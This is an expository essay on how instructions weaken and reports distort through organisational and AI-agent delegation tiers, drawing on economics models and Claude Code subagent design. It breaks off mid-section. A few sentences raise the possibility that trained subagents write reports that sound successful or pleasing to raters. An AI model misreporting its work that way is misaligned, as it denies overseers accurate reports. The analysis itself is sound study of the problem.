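# How instructions weaken and reports distort across the tiers of a delegation hierarchy

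## How orders go down and reports come up

In a delegation hierarchy, someone with a task too large for one person assigns parts of it to others, who may delegate some of their own work in turn. Ministries, armies and companies work this way, and so do many programs built on language models. Orders go down the hierarchy and reports on the work come up. Everyone in between rewrites each message before passing it on, usually making it shorter and sometimes introducing errors.

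A *tier* is one level of the hierarchy. A *brief* is the text in which a superior assigns work to the tier below, and a *report* is the text in which a subordinate tells the tier above what they did and found. The *record* behind each report consists of the files, observations and logs of what happened, which the reader of the report seldom opens. *Fidelity* is the share of a message's relevant content that is still present and correct after someone has passed it on.

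### Why there are tiers

According to a theorem in economics called the revelation principle, a single head office that collects everyone's private information and sends out all the instructions can match the results of any other division of authority (Mookherjee 2009, *Incentives in Hierarchies*). The theorem assumes that communication takes no time or effort, and under that assumption middle managers have no function.

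Real superiors have limited time and attention. The number of subordinates who report directly to one superior is the *span of control*, and if the span can't rise, a growing organisation has to add tiers. With a span of s and n levels, including the head and the workers, the bottom level holds s^(n−1) people. For example, an organisation with a span of five and five levels has 5^4 = 625 workers, below four tiers of 1, 5, 25 and 125 people. An order from the head passes through three people, each of whom restates it, before it reaches a worker.

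A span of 25 would cover the same 625 workers with two tiers above them, and the order would be restated only once on its way to each worker. But each superior would have 25 people's reports to read in the same working week, so a flatter hierarchy is still limited by how much its superiors can attend to.

Tiers also arise from the need to motivate people. An owner who can't watch all the workers hires supervisors to do it, but as Mookherjee points out, the supervisors also need a reason to make an effort, so somebody has to watch them too.

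### An order and a report in a small agency

An imaginary environmental agency has a director, a head of the water division, a district supervisor and some inspectors. The director has just had a long call with the mayor of a town where people worry about an old tannery. She writes to the division head with instructions to find out whether the private wells near the tannery are safe to drink from, to start with families with small children, and not to use the laboratory whose results the agency had to withdraw last year.

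The division head, who has a dozen other matters open, writes to the district supervisor asking him to sample the private wells around the old tannery, starting with families with children, and to have results by 30 June. The supervisor knows the area and turns this into a work sheet entry to sample the fourteen wells on Mill Lane by 20 June. The inspector sees only that entry. She doesn't know about the mayor, the children or the laboratory, and she sends her samples wherever she usually sends them.

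Her report goes up the same way. She writes that she sampled twelve of the fourteen wells and found nobody at home at the other two. Number 9 is over the limit for chromium. Number 11 is just under it, but she took that sample after three days of rain, which may have diluted the water, so someone should test it again. The supervisor writes to the division head that twelve wells on Mill Lane were sampled, that number 9 is over the chromium limit, and that its owner has been informed. The division head writes to the director that the division has tested the wells around the tannery, that one is over the limit, and that the owner knows. The director tells the mayor that the water is safe except at one house.

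The director never learns about number 11, and the inspector doesn't find out what question she was answering. The whole time, anyone in the agency could read her field notes and the laboratory's sheets at the district office.

### Omission, addition and alteration

The messages changed in three ways. *Omission* is leaving out something the sender had received, as happened to the ban on the laboratory on the way down and the advice to retest number 11 on the way up. *Addition* is putting in something that the received message gave no basis for. The supervisor added that the inspector had told the owner of number 9, assuming this because inspectors normally do, although she had never written that she had. *Alteration* is keeping an item but changing it, as when "the wells on Mill Lane" became "the wells around the tannery", a phrase that covers houses nobody visited.

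Additions can be helpful. The director set no deadline, and without one the job might have waited until autumn. But the usual measure, fidelity, is the share of relevant facts a report preserves, so it doesn't count additions. Suppose the inspector's report contains six relevant facts: twelve wells sampled, two missed, number 9 over the limit, number 11 just under, the rain, and the need for a retest. The supervisor's version preserves two of the six, a fidelity of one third, and the division head's preserves one at most. A version with all six facts and an invented seventh would have perfect fidelity and could still mislead the director, so anyone who measures distortion has to count additions separately. Fidelity also depends on which facts are relevant, which depends on what the reader has to decide. The last report is good enough for a director who only wants to know whether any well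 is over the limit.

### A task through an orchestrator and its subagents

Here, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands or searches the web, then looks at the result and chooses its next step. An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results. A *subagent* works on one assigned part in its own context, which is all the text available to the model. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models delegate, lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the mainstream tools that support this arrangement.

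An orchestrator adds a tier for a reason similar to a manager's. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes an "attention budget", meaning that the more text a model has in its context, the less accurately it recalls any given part. Handing a long search to a subagent keeps the search results out of the orchestrator's context. The orchestrator also has something like a manager's limited span, because each subagent's report takes up room in its context. Anthropic cautions users of Claude Code, its programming tool, that many detailed reports can fill a good deal of that context.

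Suppose a user has worked with Claude Code for an hour on a billing program. The user has mentioned that invoices to Norway come out wrong, and that the vendor directory is off limits because another firm maintains it. The orchestrator delegates the search for the fault to a subagent and writes a brief. The subagent starts without the conversation or the files the orchestrator has read. It has its own standing instructions, and most kinds of subagent also load the project's instruction files, though the two built-in kinds for exploring and planning do not. The user mentioned the vendor directory only in conversation, so the restriction reaches the subagent only if the orchestrator puts it in the brief. Anthropic uses this kind of rule as its example of something to restate when delegating.

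The subagent then reads forty files, runs some tests, follows two wrong leads, finds a rounding error and writes a final message. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers building on the same system, only this message returns to the orchestrator, which may summarize it again when it answers the user.

| Party | Has in view | Does not have in view |
| :- | :- | :- |
| User | The conversation and the orchestrator's answer | The subagent's report, unless the orchestrator repeats it or the user opens the log |
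| Orchestrator | The conversation, its own brief, the subagent's final report | The files the subagent read and the leads it dropped |
| Subagent | Its standing instructions, the brief, usually the project's instruction files | The conversation and whatever the orchestrator has read |

Subagents' reports are much shorter than the work they summarize. In Anthropic's 2025 account, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and often returns 1,000 to 2,000. If it uses 40,000 and returns 2,000, the orchestrator reads one twentieth as much text as the subagent processed. Reports are short partly because subagents are told to be brief. Ding and colleagues, for example, required the subagents in their test to return concise summaries.

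Claude Code scans each report before the orchestrator reads it but changes very little. If any text looks like one of the system's own messages, Claude Code inserts a backslash or adds a warning line at the top. It doesn't delete or reword anything, so any information lost between two agents is lost when one writes the report or the other reads it.

OpenAI lets the parent agent choose how much of its own context to pass down, and in Claude Code a type of subagent called a fork inherits the whole conversation. With either option, the parent doesn't have to guess what the subagent will need, but it still gets back only a final answer. *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits the brief into an instruction, which gives the objective and the criteria for success, and a selection of relevant context. The subagent works from those two alone. Its report typically consists of a short summary,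 any files or references it produced, and error messages if it failed. The paper names noisy over-sharing and the omission of something critical as opposite dangers in passing context between agents, and a brief made longer to avoid omissions runs into over-sharing.

Subagents can have their own subagents. Claude Code permits three layers below the main conversation by default, and OpenAI sets no fixed limit on depth. With three layers, two agents restate a finding from the bottom layer before the orchestrator reads it, one fewer than in the hierarchy of 625 workers.

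A record usually survives. Claude Code stores each subagent's full transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default. The orchestrator can also reopen most finished subagents, with their history intact, to ask more questions. But it needs some sign that there is something to ask about. The director of the agency was in the same position with number 11.

Something similar happens inside a single agent during *compaction*, which replaces the agent's long working history with a summary so that it can continue within its context limit. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how developers can keep the most recent turns word for word and summarize only the older ones. They can also write their own instructions for the summary if the default one drops something that a later step needs. However, Anthropic's 2025 article warns that a summary that cuts too much can lose details whose importance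 only becomes apparent later. The compacted state that OpenAI produces is opaque and not meant for human readers, so a person can't check what is missing.

Wu and Gartner (2026), in *Context Cartography*, compare an agent's context to a map, which has to leave things out to be useful. They hold that every compression distorts and that the designer can only choose which distortions to accept, a principle they borrow from map-making and don't test. More practically, they point out that compaction destroys information permanently only if nobody archived the original first. They add that a summary can omit a distinction the next agent needs and still look well formed to that agent, which then has no cue to go back to the archive.

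### Two causes, and how to tell them apart

The supervisor would send the same sentence, word for word, whatever his reason for leaving out the advice to retest number 11. He may have had one line per street on a form and thirty streets to cover, or he may have known that the division head reads only the first sentence. In either case, one of them could handle only so much information. Or the supervisor may have approved the tannery's clean-up himself some years ago and preferred not to draw attention to a second doubtful well.

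So a reader can't tell why a message was distorted from the message alone, even knowing whether something was omitted or altered. People leave out bad news on purpose as well as for lack of room, and they may misstate figures because they are tired, not only in bad faith.

Changing the circumstances can separate the causes. In one test, the report keeps its one-line form, but the inspector sends it to a supervisor from another district who has no stake in the tannery. If the retest still disappears, self-interest can't be the explanation. In a second test, the first supervisor returns, with his stake in the matter, and can write as many pages as he likes. The division head gets a free afternoon to read them, because a longer report doesn't help a reader with five minutes. If the retest disappears again, lack of room can't be the explanation.

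It is also worth testing what happens when the sender has neither a stake nor a length limit, and when the sender has both. With neither, the report should arrive nearly intact. If it doesn't, something else is distorting it, such as a supervisor's failure to understand that rain dilutes a sample. With both, the distortion may exceed the sum of the two separate effects, because a strict length limit gives a sender with something to hide an acceptable reason to leave it out.

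Economic theory has mostly studied the causes of distortion one at a time. Mookherjee notes that team theory, which goes back to Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, leaves out incentives, while the incentive models he surveys leave out the cost of processing information. As of 2009, nobody had properly combined the two approaches.

Language-model agents make the first half easy to run. A researcher can give the same record to the same subagent a hundred times and change only the permitted length of the report. A subagent has no career to protect, so it lacks the supervisor's motive. It might still have others, because training may have rewarded reports that sound successful, and a researcher would have to check for this. Compaction comes closer still to a case without conflict, since the agent that writes the summary also has to work from it.

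There are three competing views about why messages degrade between tiers and whether they must. The first, found in Oliver Williamson's 1967 model of firm size, is that people have limited attention, so part of each message is lost at every tier even when everyone wants the same thing. The second is that senders bend their reports to suit their own interests, so most of the distortion would disappear without the conflict of interest. The third is that a well-designed hierarchy can grow without losing fidelity, because the right division of work and form of report let each tier pass on everything the next one needs.

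## The view that limited attention loses something at every tier

A message can degrade as it passes through a hierarchy even if nobody hides anything. People read quickly, remember part of what they read and write down less than they remember. On this view, the loss at each tier also limits how large a hierarchy can usefully become.

### Distortion without a motive

Economists took their evidence for this from psychology. In work published in 1920 and 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass descriptive and argumentative passages along a chain by word of mouth, a procedure called serial reproduction. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reprints his conclusions. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, events changed places, and opinions were sometimes reversed.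 In one chain, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and a line drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat.

Nobody in that chain had anything to gain by producing a cat. Bartlett's participants were often well satisfied with their work and believed they had left out only unimportant details. So a superior can't protect herself by asking subordinates whether they omitted anything that matters, because they may honestly answer no.

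Roediger and colleagues reported in 2014 that virtually every study they could find using Bartlett's technique, including their own, confirmed that retelling introduces errors and that longer chains make errors more likely. In 1941 Tresselt and Spragg gave participants information beforehand that put them in a particular frame of mind, and found that it affected how much they distorted the message and in which direction. This cause of distortion is separate from a shortage of time. A supervisor who expects old tanneries to be harmless may drop the advice to retest a well even with an hour to spare and no stake in the matter.

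But officials can forward documents, keep copies and ask each other questions, which the people in Bartlett's chains could not do. His experiments are good evidence that people distort messages even without a motive, but they are a poor guide to how much of a message a ministry loses at each tier.

In their book *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described a kind of loss more typical of offices, which they called *uncertainty absorption*. It happens when someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence or the doubts behind it. For example, the environmental agency's division head read that one well was over the limit but read nothing about the inspector's doubts about number 11. The statement was true, but the division head could not discover the doubts by reading it carefully and could only decide how far to trust the supervisor.

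Uncertainty absorption is also useful, since a superior who received all the evidence would have to do everyone's work again. *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006) summarizes a related point that Kenneth Arrow made in 1974. Communication takes effort, so organisations code their information by formal or informal rules, which saves effort but loses information and introduces some rigidity. For example, a form with one line per street has no space to record rain.

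Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, wrote about "whispering down the lane" in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson, discussing his work for Econlib, quote his claim that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. If error means the share of a message that is wrong, it can't grow exponentially for long, because a share can't pass 100%. The correct share shrinks exponentially instead. If each person correctly passes on nine tenths of what they receive, 81% of the message is left after two people and 73% after three.

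Tullock concluded that some tasks need closer coordination than any hierarchy large enough to perform them can achieve, so a government that takes them on will fail however well it chooses its staff. He is better known for explaining officials' behaviour by their self-interest, but this argument doesn't assume that officials are self-interested.

### Williamson's model of the firm

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned the idea into a theory of why firms stop growing. He started from the economist Kenneth Boulding's remark that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to live in "purely imaginary worlds". Williamson used Boulding's point about size but not the one about authoritarianism. He also cited Anthony Downs's law that control from the top weakens as an organisation grows.

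Suppose a firm whose head is already fully occupied adds a tier. News from the shop floor now passes through one more person before it reaches her. There is also more of it, and she has no more time, so she can follow the new departments only by taking in less detail about the old ones. Her instructions suffer too, because she has less time to spell out each one and one more person restates it. Williamson called the combined damage *control loss*. In a passage that van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reprint, he wrote that it "will exist even if the objectives are perfectly consonant", and all the more if they are not. If he was right, a subagent with no career to protect should still lose part of what it passes on.

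The formal model has a few ingredients, which Mookherjee sets out in their simplest form. As before, a firm with n tiers and a span of s has s^(n−1) workers at the bottom. At each step down, subordinates carry out a fraction a of what their superior intended, where a lies between 0 and 1. After n−1 steps the fraction left is a^(n−1), so the firm's output is

(a·s)^(n−1).

Workers earn a wage w, and each tier earns β times as much as the one below it, with β greater than 1 and smaller than s. The firm sells each unit of output at a price P, after subtracting the cost of materials. Its profit is

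P·(a·s)^(n−1) − w·[s^(n−1) + β·s^(n−2) + … + β^(n−1)].

The terms in square brackets are the wage bill, from the workers up to the head. They add up to (s^n − β^n)/(s − β). Since β^n is much smaller than s^n in any firm of reasonable size, the wage bill is close to w·s^n/(s − β).

Dividing everything by the number of workers makes the logic easier to see. Profit per worker is about

P·a^(n−1) − w·s/(s − β).

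The cost per worker, including managers, stays the same however tall the firm grows. This agrees with Martin Beckmann's 1960 finding that administrative costs rise roughly in proportion to a firm's size and so can't limit it (recounted in Goubko and Mishin, 2008, *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*). A profitable firm could keep adding tiers forever if *a* equaled 1, but when *a* is below 1, each new tier reduces revenue per worker by the same proportion, until that revenue no longer covers the cost.

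A firm doesn't want the highest profit per worker, though. It wants the highest total, so it accepts thinner margins in exchange for s times as many workers. To find the best n, treat it as a continuous number and set the derivative of total profit to zero:

P·(a·s)^(n−1)·ln(a·s) = w·s^n·ln(s)/(s − β).

Dividing both sides by P·s^(n−1)·ln(a·s) gives

a^(n−1) = (w/P) · s/(s − β) · ln(s)/ln(a·s).

Taking logarithms, the best number of tiers is

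n* = 1 + (1/ln a) · ln[(w/P) · s/(s − β) · ln(s)/ln(a·s)].

This requires a·s to be greater than 1, since otherwise a new tier would lower output. It also requires a price high enough to make the firm worth running.

With a span of 5, wages that rise by a factor of 1.3 per tier, an output price three times the base wage, and a = 0.9, the expression in square brackets is 1/3 × 5/3.7 × 1.609/1.504, or about 0.48. Its logarithm is −0.73 and the logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105, so n* is 1 + 6.9, or 7.9. Calculating profits exactly confirms that 8 is the best whole number of tiers. A firm with seven tiers earns about 3,800 times the base wage, one with eight earns about 6,500 times the base wage, and one with nine loses about 23,400 times the base wage.

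With a = 0.8 the same formula gives 3.9, and the best whole number is 4. The next table adds a third case.

| Share carried out at each step (a) | Best number of tiers | Production workers | Share of the head's intentions carried out at the bottom |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0.80 | 4 | 125 | 51% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 78,125 | 48% |
| 0.95 | 16 | 30.5 billion | 46% |

The last column hardly changes. Wages and the price mainly determine how much loss a firm can bear before adding another tier is no longer profitable, and in this example that loss is always about half. A firm that learns to communicate better therefore adds tiers, and its workers still carry out about as little of the head's intentions as before.

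The workforce in the third column is very sensitive to a. Raising a from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by 625, and at 0.95 the best firm would employ more people than there are on Earth. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn stress that a can never quite reach 1, because human communication is never perfect. That is surely true, but a loss of 5% per tier is still too small to limit the size of any real firm. When Canbäck (2004) described the field in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, no American business had more than ten tiers or a million employees. A value of a near 0.9 fits those figures, but anyone can get a realistic firm out of the formula by choosing a suitable a.

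### Wide spans or many tiers

If some of the head's intentions are lost at each tier, a firm could try wider spans to reduce the number of tiers. The 625 workers from the earlier example are four steps from their head with a span of 5, and two steps with a span of 25. If a is 0.9 in both cases, the tall hierarchy carries out 0.9^4, or 66%, of the head's intentions, and the flat one carries out 0.9^2, or 81%. The flat hierarchy also needs only 26 superiors instead of 156.

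But a is unlikely to stay the same when each superior has a fifth as much time per subordinate. Williamson therefore also considered a version in which a falls as the span s widens, using the formula a = exp(−k·s²), where k sets how quickly attention runs out. The firm must then balance the loss from extra retellings under narrow spans against the loss from rushed briefings and hurried reading of reports under wide ones.

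In the example, the flat hierarchy keeps more of the head's intentions as long as a superior with 25 subordinates still gets more than 81% carried out, because two tiers at 81% preserve as much as four tiers at 90% (0.81^2 = 0.9^4). Whether that happens depends on the people and their work. Routine tasks may need so little explanation that a span of 25 does no harm, while 25 novel investigations would overwhelm anyone.

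The formula leaves little room for such differences. If k is set so that a is 0.9 at a span of 5, a falls to 7% at a span of 25, and about half a percent remains after two steps. If Williamson had used s in the exponent instead of s², a would be 59% at a span of 25, and 35% would remain after two steps. The tall hierarchy does better in both cases, but by very different margins. Williamson concluded from his formula that larger firms have more tiers and narrower spans, and Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on that formula.

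### Poor information leads to poor questions

Williamson's a doesn't change over time, so in his model a superior who was badly informed last month is no worse off this month. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn doubted this, because what a superior asks for depends on what she already knows. For example, the director who never heard about well number 11 won't ask for a second test of it.

The simulation models a single link between a boss and a worker, with every cause of trouble removed except noise. The worker is honest and obedient, and the boss is so intelligent that only her information limits her. She starts with perfect information. In each cycle, she gives orders and asks questions that are as good as her information allows. The worker receives both slightly garbled, acts, and replies. The reply also reaches the boss slightly garbled, and she uses it in the next cycle. The worker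 volunteers some information too, and she gets standard data, such as cash flows, without asking.

In their first version, the quality of the worker's answers was proportional to the quality of the boss's questions, and control fluctuated but never collapsed. The two researchers thought this unrealistic, so they made answer quality proportional to question quality raised to the power of 1.2. A question at 90% of full quality then gets an answer at 88%, before any noise, and a question at 50% gets one at about 44%. The penalty grows as the questions get worse, so a boss who has fallen far enough behind falls further behind with every cycle.

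With this change, control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, at unpredictable times. In the other two, it stayed high for all 100 periods but collapsed when the researchers extended the runs. From this they conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its head no longer has the information to find out what is wrong. They extend the conjecture to partnerships without bosses, where somebody still has to collect and pass on information about who knows what.

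The mechanism is plausible and useful because it explains how distorted reports could distort the next orders. The claim that collapse is inevitable is much less secure, since it depends on an exponent that nobody had measured and that the researchers added after the simpler model failed to produce a collapse. They cite Bartlett and later memory experiments for the idea that people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, but those experiments don't establish that the exponent is 1.2, or that it stays above 1 in an office where people can walk over and look. The researchers call the model a gross simplification that proves nothing.

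### Where the loss comes from

A more basic difficulty is that Williamson assumed the loss he wanted to study. Mookherjee points out that the model doesn't explain a. Bartlett's experiments motivate it, but the model treats it only as a number below 1. The model gives a firm the same formula, best size and profit whether a is 0.9 because people forget things or because they shirk. It therefore can't confirm Williamson's statement about consonant objectives, which is a premise of his argument.

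Economists have since tried to derive *a* from something more fundamental, and most of those Mookherjee surveys used incentives. In 1978, for instance, Calvo and Wellisz replaced *a* with the effort that supervised employees choose to make. This research shifted the explanation from limited attention to conflicting interests, partly because economists had good tools for analyzing incentives and poor ones for analyzing forgetting. It neither confirmed nor refuted the original idea about attention.

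Making a the same at every step is a further assumption. Bartlett found that names and numbers disappear early, which suggests that the first retelling may do more damage than the sixth, when the most easily lost details are already gone. Chains of language models are a convenient way to test this. Later steps could also lose more than earlier ones. In Goubko and Mishin's model, managers choose how much effort to put into controlling each subordinate, and the loss at each tier depends on how large a unit the manager controls. The firm has a best size if the loss grows towards the top of the hierarchy, but may have none if the loss shrinks. They found both cases possible with reasonable numbers.

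### Whether errors have to accumulate

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller rejected the accumulation itself in 1980. As van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn report their model, a message is a quantity X that each tier receives from the one before, with an error that may depend on the message:

X_L − X_(L+1) = (b − 1)·X_(L+1) + μ_L.

Here X_(L+1) is the message one tier sent, X_L is the message as the next tier understood it, and μ_L is a random error. Marris and Mueller argued that total error rises only in proportion to the length of the chain, and that with effective monitoring b could be less than 1. They concluded that organisations can grow indefinitely without losing efficiency.

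Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn answer both points. They argue that proportional growth is illogical because a tier can only garble what is still correct when it arrives. If 10% goes wrong at each step, the second step spoils 10% of the remaining 90%. They also argue that a b below 1 would mean a copy can be more faithful than its original, which no monitoring can achieve.

The first answer holds for only one kind of message. If a report is a list of findings, each of which is either passed on or lost, the losses multiply as Williamson assumed. But if the report is a single figure, such as an estimate of next year's costs, and each tier adds an independent random error, it is not illogical to say that the variance of the total error rises in proportion to the number of tiers. This still doesn't support unlimited growth, because the error keeps growing too.

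Taken literally, a b of 0.9 shrinks a message's content along with its earlier mistakes, so a true figure of 100 becomes 66 after four steps. On this reading, the critics are right that nothing has been gained. But monitoring can make a copy better than what the copyist received, which the critics deny, if the copyist has another source of information. For example, a supervisor who reads that a well contains too much "chrome-yellow" and knows the district can check the laboratory's sheet and write "chromium". With only the message, he could at best guess.

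The multiplication in Williamson's model depends on the assumption that no tier recovers what an earlier tier lost. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this assumption reasonable, and it is for an order that passes down a single line of command, but it is less reasonable where people have other routes to the same facts. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, a simulation study based on Williamson's approach, compared several such arrangements in organisations of 3 to 11 tiers. It recommends dual hierarchies for small organisations and those with high staff turnover, and mentoring for large ones with low turnover. It also finds that high control at every tier is essential where one unit's work depends on another's.

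### Tiers and performance in American manufacturing

Canbäck and colleagues tested for four disadvantages of size, which Williamson had listed in a later book, in 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million, using 1998 as their base year. One is communication distortion, which Williamson attributed to managers' limited capacity to take in information. The others are alienated employees, senior managers who lose touch and look after themselves, and the difficulty of rewarding individuals properly in a large firm.

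They estimated all the relationships together, along with the advantages of size and how each firm was organised. Larger firms showed more of all four disadvantages. In the simplified version of the analysis, two of these clearly hurt performance, as firms with insulated managers grew more slowly and firms with weak incentives were less profitable. For each finding, chance alone would produce so strong a result less than one time in a thousand.

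The results for communication distortion were inconclusive. Its estimated effect on profitability was negative but small, and an effect at least that strong would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Its estimated effect on growth in the full analysis was slightly positive and also indistinguishable from chance. The evidence was therefore clearer for the disadvantages that involve people's interests than for the one that comes from limited attention.

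This is weaker evidence against the attention view than it looks, because the researchers had no messages to compare and used the number of tiers in each firm as their only indicator of distortion. Canbäck had that number for only 386 of the 784 firms. The finding that distortion increases with size therefore shows only that larger firms have more tiers, which nobody disputed. The researchers also used rough indicators for the other disadvantages, measuring managers' insulation by the age of the company and its officers' years of service, and incentives by research spending as a share of sales.

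The number of tiers is also a poor guide to how much is lost at each one. In Williamson's own model, the firms with the highest a choose the most tiers because they lose the least at each, so a firm may have many tiers because its people communicate well. To measure the loss, somebody would have to compare what the inspector wrote with what the director read.

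## The view that reports are bent by the senders' interests

The supervisor who once approved the tannery's clean-up has a reason to leave out the second doubtful well, even if he and the division head have plenty of time. On this view, he is typical, because superiors hand out money and promotions largely on the basis of reports, so the people who write them stand to gain or lose by what they include. A longer form would only give them more room to write what suits them.

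### Screening that favours the sender

Anthony Downs, an economist and consultant to the RAND Corporation, gave the classic account in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He had summarized its hypotheses in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), where he assumed that officials follow their own interests at least part of the time. Some are "climbers", who want power, income and prestige. Others are "conservers", who want to keep what they have and avoid trouble. Still others have mixed motives. They are loyal to a policy, an organisation or the whole country, but also enjoy influence.

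A sender's interest can be unselfish. A division head who believes in his division may play down a mistake that would cost the division part of its budget, even if he gains nothing himself.

Downs concluded that officials inevitably distort the information they send up, and that the distortions often accumulate from level to level. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Orders also change on the way down, because each official interprets them to benefit himself, his section or his favourite policy. As a result, nobody can control everything a large organisation does. Its head may also not want to find out the details. Downs expected top officials to know that much of the activity below them makes no sense given the formal goals, and to go to great lengths to avoid outside investigations.

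A mild preference for good news grows as reports pass through successive officials. Suppose inspectors write 100 favourable findings and 100 unfavourable ones, and three officials in turn decide what to pass on. Each passes on 90% of the favourable findings he receives and 60% of the unfavourable ones. The director gets 73 favourable findings and 22 unfavourable ones, so 77% of what she reads is good news, although the true figure is 50%. If the officials were merely short of time and passed on 75% of both kinds, she would get 42 of each, which is less information but in the correct proportion.

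This suggests that researchers could tell the two causes apart, without knowing anyone's motives, by comparing the mix of findings at the bottom with the mix at the top. But the test isn't conclusive, because good news is often shorter. "The water is safe" takes four words, while the case for retesting well number 11 involves a reading just under the limit, three days of rain and some chemistry. An essay at Econlib on expert advice in large organisations points out that experts have to choose what to include and that plain language can lose the precision of technical terms. An honest official in a hurry could therefore leave out more bad news than good. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare good and bad news of similar length and difficulty.

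Downs treated the two causes as compatible. The officials he describes have limited time and can absorb only so much information about any one problem. He expected their biases to produce policies that take too little account of uncertainty, especially under high time pressure.

### Promotion for welcome reports

Tullock's argument about whispering down the lane did not depend on self-interest, but he also explained why officials would shade their reports. Coyne summarizes his reasoning in *The Politics of Bureaucracy and the Failure of Post-War Reconstruction*. A government office has no profits by which to judge an employee's work, so the surest way to advance is to please one's superior. Most officials are in the middle of the hierarchy, and they judge their subordinates by the same standard their superiors apply to them.

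According to Econlib's *Inside Leviathan*, superiors who can't measure performance fall back on flattery, seniority and popularity. Employees' reports on their own work are especially open to abuse because they're often the superior's main evidence of how the work went. If superiors promote people whose reports please them over those who are candid, the middle tiers could, after some years, be full of people who write pleasing reports, even if nobody ever decided to lie. An agent trained by raters who saw only its reports would face similar selection.

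Tullock's two problems also call for conflicting remedies. Letting subordinates decide more for themselves reduces garbling, because fewer people have to retell each message. But it gives subordinates more freedom to pursue their own goals, and their superiors know less about how they use that freedom.

Interests can affect the receiving end too. Coyne writes that during planning for the reconstruction of Iraq, officials reportedly ignored memos from the Office of Stability and Peace Operations while Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz advanced their own agendas, a problem that more careful memos would not have solved.

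### A supervisor who can be paid to find nothing

Downs and Tullock both proposed ways to check on subordinates, such as duplicate channels of information and random inspections. In 1986 the French economist Jean Tirole published a model of what happens when the person doing the checking can be bribed. Mookherjee describes this model in detail.

An owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The worker's output depends on his effort and on working conditions, which may be good or bad. The worker knows the conditions, but the owner doesn't. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, which he can hide but can't fabricate.

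Suppose an effort of a yields an output of a in bad conditions and a + 4 in good ones, and the worker needs a payment of a²/20 to make up for the trouble and fatigue. In bad conditions, the owner asks for an output of 8 and pays 3.2, which just makes up for the worker's effort. In good conditions, the worker could produce the same 8 with an effort of only 4, for which 0.8 would be enough. He could claim that conditions were bad, collect 3.2 and be 2.4 better off. Without a supervisor, the owner has to pay him at least 2.4 more than his effort requires in good conditions, or he will make that false claim.

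A supervisor's proof of good conditions makes that payment unnecessary, so the worker would pay him up to 2.4 to report that he found nothing.

An earlier version of the paper, Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), shows why this is a problem. If side deals are impossible, the owner can get honest reports by paying the supervisor a fixed salary, since he then gains nothing by lying. Once side deals are possible, that salary makes him easy to bribe, because he keeps it even if he lies.

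The owner can pay the supervisor a bonus of 2.4 whenever he produces proof of good conditions, and lower his basic salary to make up for it. If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, this solves the problem at no cost. But whether he finds proof is partly luck, and a cautious supervisor wants extra pay for an uncertain income. The owner can also make pretending less attractive by asking for an output of 6 instead of 8 in bad conditions. The worker then gains only 1.6 by pretending, so a smaller bonus is enough, but output is lower whenever conditions really are bad.

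Under the best contract for the owner, the supervisor tells the truth. The conflict of interest still costs the owner money in bonuses and lost output, so counting false reports would understate the damage. Tirole makes the related point that real organisations often avoid the problem by not asking supervisors for information. Employers seldom ask foremen to estimate how hard their workers try, and they replace the foremen's judgement with rules. One such rule forbids foremen to grant a day off, even when only they know that it would do no harm.

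Without such a contract, the owner sees proof of bad conditions, which helps the worker, but not proof of good conditions. She therefore believes conditions on the shop floor are worse than they are, the opposite of what Downs predicted. The direction of a report's bias depends on what the reader will do with it. People exaggerate their success to someone who decides promotions, and their difficulties to someone who sets targets.

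The model also includes something like limited attention, because the supervisor sometimes looks and finds nothing. The owner receives the same report whether the supervisor found nothing or was paid to keep quiet.

Bribes are rare in most offices, and Tirole argued that employees usually influence a supervisor's reports with favours instead. He drew on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who had studied a Parisian accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found it very hard to get information from foremen about their own shops, because the foremen mostly sided with their workers. In return, the workers gave them a better atmosphere and less trouble, and blamed people higher up when things went wrong. Affection alone may also bias a report, as when a teacher defends her class to the head of the school. These arrangements depend on people working together for a long time,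 so the close relationships that help a supervisor understand the work also give him reasons to protect the people who do it.

Tirole rightly called some of this evidence casual, but shortage of time is a poor explanation for what Crozier saw. A foreman spends all day in his shop, and if he were overworked, he would forget his workers' achievements as readily as their faults.

### Why vague reports can be the best available

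The supervisor in Tirole's model reports proof, but many reports contain only a judgement, such as how long a repair will take or how much a clean-up will cost, and the sender can write any figure he likes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a reader can learn from such a report when the sender's interests differ slightly from the reader's.

Suppose the district supervisor knows how much a clean-up needs, while the director knows only that the amount is between zero and one million, with every amount equally likely. The director wants to grant exactly what the clean-up needs, but the supervisor wants her to grant 50,000 more, which is one twentieth of the range. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and the amount they wanted, so large errors matter disproportionately to both.

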